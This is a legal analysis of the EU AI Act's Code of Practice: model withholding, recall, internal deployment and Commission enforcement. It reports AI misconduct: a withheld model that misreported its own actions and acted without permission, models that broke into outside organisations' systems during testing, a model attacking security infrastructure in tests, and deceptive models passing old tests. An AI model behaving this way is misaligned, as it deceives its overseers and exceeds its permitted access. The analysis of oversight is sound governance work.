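| Recall | Use by those who already have the model | The provider switches off access for existing customers | The provider can only ask users to delete their copies |

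A provider can easily recall a hosted model because the provider or a cloud partner controls the servers it runs on. If a partner runs the model, the provider needs a contractual right to have it switched off and should obtain that right before launch. A copy installed on a customer's own hardware is harder to recall, but the provider knows who has it.

Withdrawing a hosted model without recalling it is rarely enough, because existing customers can still misuse it and continuing to serve them arguably still counts as making the model available. Withdrawal alone suits risks that grow with the number of users, which may include harmful manipulation.

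### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files. Once a provider publishes these files, anyone can copy and alter them and run the model without contacting the provider. The copies keep working even if the provider deletes the original download.

In summer 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed its first open-weight model in several years to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. It had already delayed the launch once. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Altman's quoted explanation did not cite the Code. OpenAI published the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

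A provider that asks the public to delete its weights might still be carrying out a "recall", since the Act defines the term by a measure's aim. But the request would not meet the follow-up duty, which requires measures that ensure the risks are acceptable. A signatory's determination that the risks are acceptable therefore has to hold for as long as people can use the weights.

The assessment is more demanding when users can download the model, because filters on the provider's servers do not apply to a downloaded copy and users can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Code lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails as a possible source of risk, and Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that suit the release strategy and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The signatory should assume that some users will run the model without safeguards. Its safety margin must also allow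 for tools and training methods that outsiders will develop later.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the ability to recall a model can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a favourable determination is wrong, and that a wrongly approved model has a 2% yearly chance of causing severe harm. If the model is hosted and its provider discovers the mistake and recalls it after three months, the chance of severe harm from the decision is about 0.05%. If the weights are public and people use them for five years, it is about 0.96%, or 19 times as high. The real difference could be smaller if newer models replace the old one or defences improve, and larger if users make the model more capable.

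The Code does not forbid publishing weights. Publishing them lets outside researchers examine the model closely and lets defenders adapt it without depending on the provider. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another may prevent little harm. But the signatory must still find the overall risk acceptable.

Measure 5.1 suggests the compromise of offering hosted access first and publishing the weights later. The hosted period can reveal unexpected abilities and common forms of misuse. It reveals much less about what people will do once they can remove the safeguards, so the provider needs separate tests before publishing the weights.

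### Restrictions short of withholding

The right restriction depends on how the harm would occur. The table shows how well the main options are likely to work against the four specified risks.

| Restriction | Most useful against | Least useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Access for vetted users only | Hacking and weapons misuse by people the provider would reject | Loss of control; misuse of stolen accounts |
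| Limits on volume or speed | Mass manipulation; attacks that need many runs of the model | One dangerous answer about a pathogen |
| Switching off tools or functions | Loss of control; automated hacking | Harm that requires only advice |
| New licence terms | Careless use by law-abiding businesses | Anyone willing to break the terms |
| Staged access | Problems that tests missed | Severe harm during the first stage |

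Vetting users works well for cyber risk because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A company has a legitimate reason to look for flaws in its own browser, but the same request from a criminal group would be alarming, and the provider may not be able to tell from the request alone who sent it. However, vetting tends to favour large organisations over independent researchers.

A licence restricts how a model is used legally, not technically. A provider can forbid customers to connect a model to industrial control systems, and most businesses will obey, but the licence will not deter someone already planning a crime. Once weights are published, a new licence generally cannot revoke permissions already granted under the old one.

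Staged access reduces risk only if the provider is prepared to stop between stages. A company that opens access to 1,000 users in the first week and everyone in the second, whatever happens, has only delayed full release by a week. The provider should decide beforehand what evidence would justify each expansion.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from all outside users. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

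News reports differed on whether this was permanent. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) said OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. Zeff's report that the company would focus on making future models safer supports Ray's account.

Jain referred to OpenAI's own "bar" for safety and alignment, and Beaumont's report does not mention the Code. The decision is consistent with the withholding measure, but this does not show that the measure caused it. The problems were relevant to the Code, which lists deception and misalignment with human intent as possible sources of loss of control. OpenAI would also have struggled to treat GPT-6.1 Astra as "similarly safe" to its predecessor on loss of control.

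Withholding suited these problems better than vetting customers would have, because a model that misreports its actions can mislead an honest customer as easily as a criminal. OpenAI could have removed GPT-6.1 Astra's tools or required approval for each step. But the model's main attraction was that it could handle tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), so those limits would have removed much of its commercial value without making it more honest.

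OpenAI had treated the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, differently. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities and would expand safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that the model reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

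The release began on 3 September, just under four weeks after the slowdown was announced. It went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI restricted the model's most dangerous abilities for longer than the model itself. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, but gave no date. It also made the model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considered higher risk. A company can therefore restrict one capability and sell the rest of the model widely, provided that users cannot easily get around the restriction.

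*Path to Astra* justifies the release under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe risks, and does not cite the Code. OpenAI says its separate Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements, including the Code. The same evidence may have supported a determination under the Code, but the public explanation for Astra does not mention one.

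Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking ability, more narrowly. MacRumors (2026) reported on 7 August that Anthropic limited it to selected companies, including Apple, because it could exploit software flaws as well as find them. The restriction therefore covered the whole model, not just its cyber functions. In early September, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's launch to this release. Neither outlet gave an end date for the restriction or presented the Code as Anthropic's reason for it.

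Under the Code, a release like Mythos's would count as restricted supply if any of the selected companies received the model on the EU market, so the signatory would still need a favourable determination for that group.

### Withholding a model only in the EU

A signatory might sell a model in the United States but withhold it in the EU. This would satisfy a literal reading of the first step of the follow-up duty, because "making available on the market" refers to the EU market, but it would not necessarily make the risks acceptable.

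The systemic risks in the Code are those with a significant impact on the EU market, but the person who causes the harm may be anywhere. A criminal in another country could use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon, and a pathogen released abroad could spread to the EU. Withholding the model only in the EU does little about such risks. It is more useful against manipulation that depends on large numbers of Europeans using the product.

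The Code's opening condition also covers use by "other actors", with no geographical limit. A signatory that has judged a model's cyber risk unacceptable would therefore find it hard to reconcile launching it in California with the withholding measure.

A serious counter-argument is that the Act governs providers that place models on the EU market. If a company never supplies a model there, Article 55 may not apply to that model, and a voluntary code meant to demonstrate compliance with the Act could hardly extend the article's reach. Enforcement is therefore doubtful even where the risk clearly reaches Europe.

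The objection is less convincing if the signatory sells a weaker version of the same model in the EU. The Code generally treats all the versions that together create a risk as one model, so the signatory would have to consider the stronger American version in its assessment. On balance, withholding a model only in the EU satisfies the measure if it makes the risk to the EU acceptable, which it will seldom do for cyber or biological risks.

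### What reopens the decision after release

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code gives five examples of such grounds. The situations in the right-hand column are invented.

| Ground for an update | Possible situation |
|---|---|
| A condition listed in the Model Report has occurred | Attackers get past the filters more often than the report allowed for |
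| The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed or will change | The provider lets the model spend ten times as much computing power on each answer |
| Its use or integration has changed or will change | A customer connects it to software that manages a power grid |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | A competitor's model escapes from its test environment |
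| New evidence casts doubt on the assessment | A better test reveals an ability that the old one missed |

An update on these grounds requires a new full assessment under Measure 1.2. If the new determination is unfavourable, the withholding measure applies again.

The fourth ground can make one company's incident relevant to its competitors. MacRumors reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing in July 2026, and that Anthropic found Claude had done something similar. A signatory with a comparable model could not assume its own report was still sound just because its model was not involved.

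The deadline for the assessment and update depends on the cause. If the signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish both before it makes the change available on the market. Otherwise, it should finish them within a reasonable time of learning of the cause. A signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this if nothing relevant about the model has changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to a reference model for every identified risk.

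The Code does not state whether a model may stay on the market during an unplanned reassessment. A signatory could argue that its earlier determination stands until it makes a new one. This argument is reasonable when the doubt is minor, but much less so when the evidence points to an unacceptable risk, because the duty to follow up begins as soon as an adverse result is reasonably foreseeable. A careful provider would restrict the affected function immediately and complete the assessment afterwards.

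### Monitoring and serious incidents

A signatory can act on these grounds only if it knows about them, so Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware. If the signatory uses the model in its own products, it must monitor the model there too.

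Signatories must also give outside evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' written reasoning where available. The exception is a model that qualifies as similarly safe for the risk being evaluated. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A company that restricts a model to a few customers therefore still has to let independent researchers examine it.

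Monitoring is much harder for published weights. The provider cannot log what people do on their own computers, so it depends on public evidence and reports from others. It may discover misuse only after it has caused harm, when the provider can no longer recall the model.

Commitment 9 sets short deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They run from the time the signatory learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, and apply except in exceptional circumstances:

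- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights.

In its first report on an incident, the signatory must explain what, if anything, it has done or intends to do in response. It does not have to announce a restriction, and reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But under the Code, an incident is resolved only after the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Until then, the signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. A provider that left a dangerous function running would have to defend that choice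 in each update.

### What a signatory must show before restoring access

The signatory must complete the mitigation and reassessment steps of the withholding measure before restoring access after an adverse determination, and its evidence should address the reason for the restriction. A provider that stopped supply because attackers got past its filters should show that skilled attackers now fail, since good scores on general safety tests are not enough. If the model was deceptive, the provider should use new tests as well as the old ones, because the model may have learned to pass the old tests without becoming more honest.

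OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra included tests in which users tried to get around the model's cyber safeguards. The model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also used filters and account monitoring. A determination should therefore rest on how well all the safeguards work together against repeated attacks.

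OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure when given very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests OpenAI ran. Even with no attempts in 100 independent tests, the true rate could still be about 3%, which could matter for a model that performs millions of tasks. OpenAI warned that the figures described behaviour under test conditions, not normal use.

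The signatory can restore access in stages, and each determination needs to cover only the users and functions the signatory is about to allow. Evidence from 50 vetted security firms may justify admitting 500 more. It is little help in predicting what anonymous users would do, so opening the model to the public would require further adversarial testing.

A successor to a withheld model needs its own determination. The problems found in the first model are part of the evidence for that determination, particularly if the two models share training methods or data. In a case like GPT-6.1 Astra's, the AI Office could reasonably ask for the successor's results on the same tests of honesty and unauthorised action, and on new tests that the developer did not use in training.

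## Models used inside the company and never sold

A company can use a model for months before any customer sees it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and Anthropic made substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before launching it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives these examples and cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

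Much internal use of models is ordinary office work. Researchers worry more about companies using models to build their successors, because people may lose the ability to understand or control those successors. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. It also requires a Model Report to describe any use of the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

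A company could judge a model too dangerous to sell and still use it internally, with access to the company's own code and servers. Whether the company may do so depends on how far the AI Act applies before release, and the Act's provisions support conflicting answers.

### The case that the duty starts before release

Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development, and the withholding measure makes both development and use depend on the acceptance determination. A duty that began only when a model was first supplied would not cover most of its development. The word "development" would still have some effect, though, because companies continue to train models after release.

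Under Recital 114, providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks along the model's entire lifecycle. Recital 115 applies the same lifecycle scope to cybersecurity, where appropriate. This makes sense because thieves can steal a model's weights before launch.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. From then on, the Commission expects developers to assess risks continuously, and more thoroughly before key decisions. It also tells developers to estimate their training compute before the run begins. An estimate above the threshold starts the two-week notification period, so the notice may be due before training starts.

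This notification rule is the best evidence for an early start. It is in an article of the Act, not just a recital. But a duty to notify is much weaker than a duty to stop, and legislators may only have wanted to give the regulator time to prepare.

### The case that it does not

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until a model reaches the market or goes into service, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exclusion. According to recital 97, the duties for models apply once they are on the market. The European Commission's Q&A page on the Act, *Scope and objectives*, lists research, development and prototyping before release among the exemptions.

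The Act also treats models differently from systems. It applies to a company that places a system on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. For models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, so a developer could argue that legislators deliberately left out internal use. California's SB 53, by contrast, mentions internal use.

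Recital 25 partly rebuts this argument. The research exclusion does not remove the duty to comply once the resulting system goes on the market or into service. Article 2(8) therefore exempts work before deployment but may not exempt the deployment itself, even if only the company's staff use the system.

The recitals on the lifecycle cannot settle the question alone, because under the case law Pistillo cites, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

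One compromise would be to treat assessment of the risks that arise during development as a condition of lawful release. A company would have no enforceable duty while it developed a model, so it would not breach Article 55 if it trained a dangerous model and then scrapped it. This interpretation fits Article 2(8) well but does not explain why notification can be due so early.

Signatories have promised more than this compromise would require, because the Code applies to development before release. But the Code cannot extend the Act's scope, so if Article 55 does not cover a model, the Commission would struggle to penalise a signatory for continuing to use it internally.

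### When internal use counts as placing on the market

The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when a model is on the market, so a developer may bring a model under the Act by using it internally, even if the model has no customers. Pistillo examines two ways this could happen.

One argument for treating internal use as placing a model on the market depends on a broad reading of "commercial activity" in the definition of making a model available. The Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. By analogy, a company that gives a model to its staff in Paris might be placing it on the market. This reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, and Pistillo acknowledges that it would remove most of the difference between placing on the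 market and putting into service.

Pistillo finds the other argument more persuasive. Companies usually build a model into a system with tools, data and permissions, such as a coding agent. Giving that system to staff in the EU arguably puts it into service for the company's own use. Under recital 97, the model inside it then counts as being on the market.

The argument's weakness is that it relies on a recital for a trigger that Article 2(1)(a) does not contain for models. It also requires a link to the EU. If only staff in California used the agent, the company would not be supplying it for its own use in the EU. A developer could therefore avoid being covered on this basis by denying its European offices access to the agent, which would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of the model.

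Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act covered internal AI systems but not general-purpose models or the systems built on them, it would regulate a company's weaker internal tools and exempt its most powerful ones. That would be strange, though legislators sometimes leave such gaps.

The European Commission accepts part of this reasoning in its guidelines. It treats a model as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that checks every message sent to a public chatbot would probably count as being on the market, as would one that ranks job applicants in Dublin, but one that only summarises staff meetings might not.

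Research on future models is harder to classify. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, improved the efficiency of the company's data centres, chip design and AI training. Google could argue that it would have offered its products without that help, only more slowly or at greater cost. This argument is less convincing when a company hands over more of its development work to a model.

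The European Commission's 2024 answers exclude models with systemic risk from the exception for internal processes, so whether a process is essential may not matter for these models. The 2025 guidelines do not repeat this exclusion in their list of examples, so it would help if the AI Office confirmed whether it still applies.

### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a company has specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Unlike the exemption in Article 2(8), this one continues to apply after the model or system goes into use.

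The AI Act's research exemption is narrow because it covers only models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A company that uses the same model for research, customer support and legal work cannot rely on it. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, but the Act does not define either.

Pistillo looks for a definition of scientific research in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. There, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas product research can extend to full-scale production. If the same distinction were applied to AI, the exemption could cover a model trained to display a particular fault so that researchers can study it, but it would not cover a system that makes the company's next product cheaper to train.

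Pistillo recognises that the comparison has limits. Size is not a reliable test, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and is still a scientific project. Purpose can also be unclear, because a discovery made out of curiosity may become the basis of the next commercial model. Even so, a developer probably cannot use this exemption for a frontier model that it also intends to sell.

### Three kinds of unreleased model

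The answer differs according to the model's relationship to what the company already sells.

| Model | Is it on the EU market? | Case for a duty to stop internal use |
|---|---|---|
| A model that the company never releases | Only if internal use counts | Weak, unless the model supports a service or runs in an internal system in the EU |
| An unreleased successor from a new pre-training run | Not yet | Uncertain; stronger if the company intends to release it |
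| An unreleased version of a model already on sale | Yes, under the Commission's guidelines | Strong |

The case for applying the obligations to an internal model is strongest when it is an unreleased version of a model already on the market, because the European Commission regards all of a provider's development after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company sells a model with safeguards while its staff use a version without them, further work on the model no longer takes place "prior to" market placement, as the exclusion in Article 2(8) requires. The company could reply that Article 2(8) applies to each version separately, but the Commission expressly rejects treating different stages of development as different models in its guidelines.

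If a company makes "version 6" by training "version 5" further, the guidelines treat them as one model, so the product name does not determine which row applies. A new pre-training run would normally produce a new model, even if the company kept the old name. This distinction would matter for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September, if the company continued to use it internally. The Commission would treat it and GPT-6 Astra as one model if both came from the same pre-training run.

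The rules for a successor model from a new training run depend largely on what the company plans to do with it. A company that intends to sell the model must assess it before release, and the Commission expects that work to begin during training. If the company then withholds the model because it has not found the risks acceptable, the model may never be released. On the narrow interpretation of the Act, withholding it would leave it unregulated.

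This would be a perverse result for the withholding measure, which is a good reason to prefer the broader interpretation where the text allows it. But the text offers little support for a duty to stop if the company never intended to sell the model and does not use it in the EU.

### The July 2026 incidents and the Commission's inquiries

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had breached Hugging Face's systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 31 July senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

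*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports another such incident at Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. All these incidents happened during testing, so they raise the question of whether the Act applies to a developer's own use of a model.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described the AI Office's first information requests on 9 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

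On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient. Uuk writes that in November the Commission asked for more information about the incidents, the companies' responses, and reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

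Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The doubters told Euronews that the research exemption covers testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. If Herbosch is right about OpenAI, at least one duty in Article 55 can apply to an incident during testing, but that would not by itself mean the company also had to stop using the model.

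Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. This does not settle the dispute, because a company that intended to keep its test in a closed environment can argue that an accidental escape does not meet the definition.

The two models in the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, may also belong in different rows of the table. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, the Commission has a strong argument that the Act applied to its testing. That is harder to argue for the unreleased model, unless both models came from the same pre-training run or OpenAI was using the unreleased one in a way that counts as placing it on the market.

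Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation.

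### What each outcome would mean

If the Act covers testing and internal use before release, the withholding measure's wording on development and use would have a basis in the Act. A signatory without a favourable determination would have to stop the internal activities that create the unacceptable risk, even though the restrictions listed in the measure concern only the market. It might have to disconnect the model from the internet, remove its access to company code or stop running it without supervision.

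The company would not necessarily have to switch the model off. Developers need to run a model to find out how dangerous it is and whether their mitigations work, so a complete ban could prevent the reassessment that the measure requires. A sensible limit would stop routine use but allow testing under tighter containment.

The Act covers only models already on the market. A signatory might therefore have to stop using an unreleased version of a product it sells, but could keep using a more capable model from a new pre-training run. Companies would have more freedom with the models they understand least, and a reason to delay release, since releasing a model would bring their internal use of it under the Act.

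If the research exemption covers the incidents, testing before release would create no enforceable duty to stop. The signatory's promise would remain in the Code, but the AI Office would receive no Model Report on a model the company never released. Closing the gap would probably require an amendment, for example to make the Act apply when a company puts a model into service for its own use.

The Commission could find that a company inadequately assessed the risks of a model already on sale, using the test incident as evidence. This is probably its safest legal course, because it would not have to establish that the Act covers models that have never reached the market. The finding would support a duty to assess risks properly during testing, but would leave open when a company must stop using a model internally.

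Even a broader decision by the Commission would not be final. Only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, and a company could ask the EU courts to annul the decision. Until the courts rule, a signatory that keeps using an unreleased model without a favourable determination is relying on Article 2(8) to excuse conduct that the ordinary wording of the withholding measure forbids.

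## How the Commission can check a decision and overrule it

If the AI Office finds a signatory's reasons for releasing a model unconvincing, the AI Act gives the Commission a series of powers, from informal talks with the company to a recall of the model and a fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks the powers over documents, evaluations and fines among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. As of 6 December 2026, the request for information was the only formal power the Commission was publicly known to have used against a provider.

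### What can start an inquiry

Under Article 88, a national authority that finds a problem with a general-purpose model can ask the Commission to act, but only if the authority needs that help for its own tasks.

Article 89 directs the AI Office to monitor providers' compliance, including signatories' adherence to the Code, whether or not anyone complains. Companies that build products on a model can also lodge a reasoned complaint against its provider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a dedicated channel for those companies, alongside the whistleblower tool. The complaint tool for the general public covers providers of AI systems, such as chatbots.

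The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the office a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of the members to agree, currently 31 people. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the AI Board, but it does not have to, and it can also use them without an alert.

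### From informal talks to a recall

| Step | Legal condition | What the Commission can seek |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | None; the office may hold one before each of the next three steps | Explanations and, before a measure, an offer of commitments |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The material is documentation required by Article 53 or 55, or is necessary to assess compliance | Documents and answers by a set date |
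| Evaluation (Article 92) | The office has consulted the AI Board, and either the information received is insufficient to assess compliance or the office is investigating systemic risk | Access to the model |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate; mitigation also requires serious concern arising from an evaluation | Mitigation, restricted supply, withdrawal or recall |
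| Fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act or failed to comply with one of the requests above | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose a signatory releases a model because it determined that the model's filters prevent enough criminal hacking. A month later, an outside researcher repeatedly gets past the filters. The AI Office could first invite the signatory to explain its testing, and then request the original test plan, the raw results and the internal records of the decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

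A formal request is useful even if the office already has the Model Report, because the signatory sends that report under the Code but answers the request under the Act. If the answer repeats a misleading claim from the report, the Commission can fine the signatory whether or not the model is dangerous.

The office could next test the model itself. *Article 92* allows this to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risk. To assess compliance, the office must first have found the information from its requests insufficient. It can investigate systemic risk without first making that finding, particularly after an alert from the panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board but does not need the board's consent.

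The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to disable logs that would record what the evaluators do. In the example, testers could attack the filters and then examine the model without them, and the company would not see which attacks they had tried. The results would show how often the filters fail, but would provide much less evidence about how many criminals would try to get past them.

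### The conditions for a recall

Point (a) of *Article 93* lets the European Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. It omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, so point (a) gives the Commission no express power to make a provider redo a poor risk assessment. Point (b) lets the Commission request mitigation, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Point (c) covers restriction, withdrawal and recall, and does not mention an evaluation.

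Read literally, the Act sets the fewest conditions for the most drastic measures. A provider facing a recall without an evaluation would argue that the recall is hardly "necessary and appropriate" when the Commission has neither tested the model nor tried a milder measure. The Commission could reply that legislators attached the evaluation requirement only to point (b), and that an attack in progress may leave no time for tests. The literal reading is defensible, but outside an emergency the Commission would be wise to evaluate first. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act.

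None of these conditions refers to the signatory's own acceptance criteria. If the Commission can justify its concern about a specific model, it can therefore request a restriction even if the company stayed within its own limit. This partly offsets the discretion the Code gives signatories. The Commission may find it easier to show that one model's safeguards do not work than to prove that a company's general limit is too high.

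The provider can settle the matter by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. The company in the example might offer to limit hacking functions to vetted security firms. If the commitments address the systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings for a fine if the provider breaks such commitments or if the model's risks change significantly.

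The Act calls all of these measures "requests". A provider that refuses one risks a fine, so a request to withdraw a model works much like an order. But the Commission does not control the provider's servers, and under these articles it can only fine a provider that still refuses.

### Stopping a release before it happens

Article 93 lists restriction, withdrawal and recall, but not withholding. Under the July 2026 regulation, however, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens fine proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must first make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, which means a finding based on a first examination of the evidence. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

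This is the closest thing the Commission has to a veto over a release. It would matter most for a model whose provider plans to publish the weights, because a recall could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

The power would be hard to use before a model launches, because the Model Report may arrive only on launch day. The AI Office would probably need an earlier warning from a whistleblower or from informal contact with the company. The Commission would also have to identify an infringement, and lawyers dispute whether Article 55 applies before a model reaches the market.

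A company could also challenge the power's legal basis. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which authorise detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures, so a company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had not granted. The Commission could answer that its proceedings would achieve little if serious damage occurred before they began. No court has ruled on the question.

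### Breaking the Code and breaking the Act

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to answer a request for information properly;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give access for an evaluation.

The Commission cannot fine a signatory simply for ignoring the withholding measure, because breaking the Code is not one of the listed grounds for a fine. It has to show that the same conduct infringed the Act, most likely the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

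A signatory that launches a model before completing its acceptance determination has broken the Code, but it could still argue that it had met Article 55 if its tests had already shown that the risks were low and the safeguards strong. A signatory that launches after its own tests show that the safeguards fail has probably broken both the Code and Article 55. Its Framework would then be useful evidence of intent or negligence, because the company had written down in advance what it needed to do.

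Signing also changes what the Commission examines. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. It expects other providers to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. It warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

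When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to take commitments in codes of practice into account, and the guidelines describe commitments that a company has implemented as a possible mitigating factor. A commitment that the company broke should not reduce the fine, and Article 101 does not expressly prevent the Commission from treating it as a reason for a higher one.

### What a fine could cost

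The maximum depends on the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. Suppose a provider had a turnover of EUR 20 billion, an invented figure.

3% × EUR 20 billion = EUR 600 million

This is more than EUR 15 million, so the maximum is EUR 600 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. Below that, the fixed limit applies. A company with a turnover of EUR 40 million could face a fine of up to EUR 15 million, or 37.5% of its annual turnover.

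The fine may be much lower than the maximum, since the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the amount proportionate. For example, if the Commission started at 0.5% of the larger company's turnover, or EUR 100 million, and deducted a fifth because the company had implemented most of the Code, the fine would be EUR 80 million. If the company had made EUR 300 million in extra profit by launching early, it would still have gained from breaking the rule. The maximum fine would have removed that gain.

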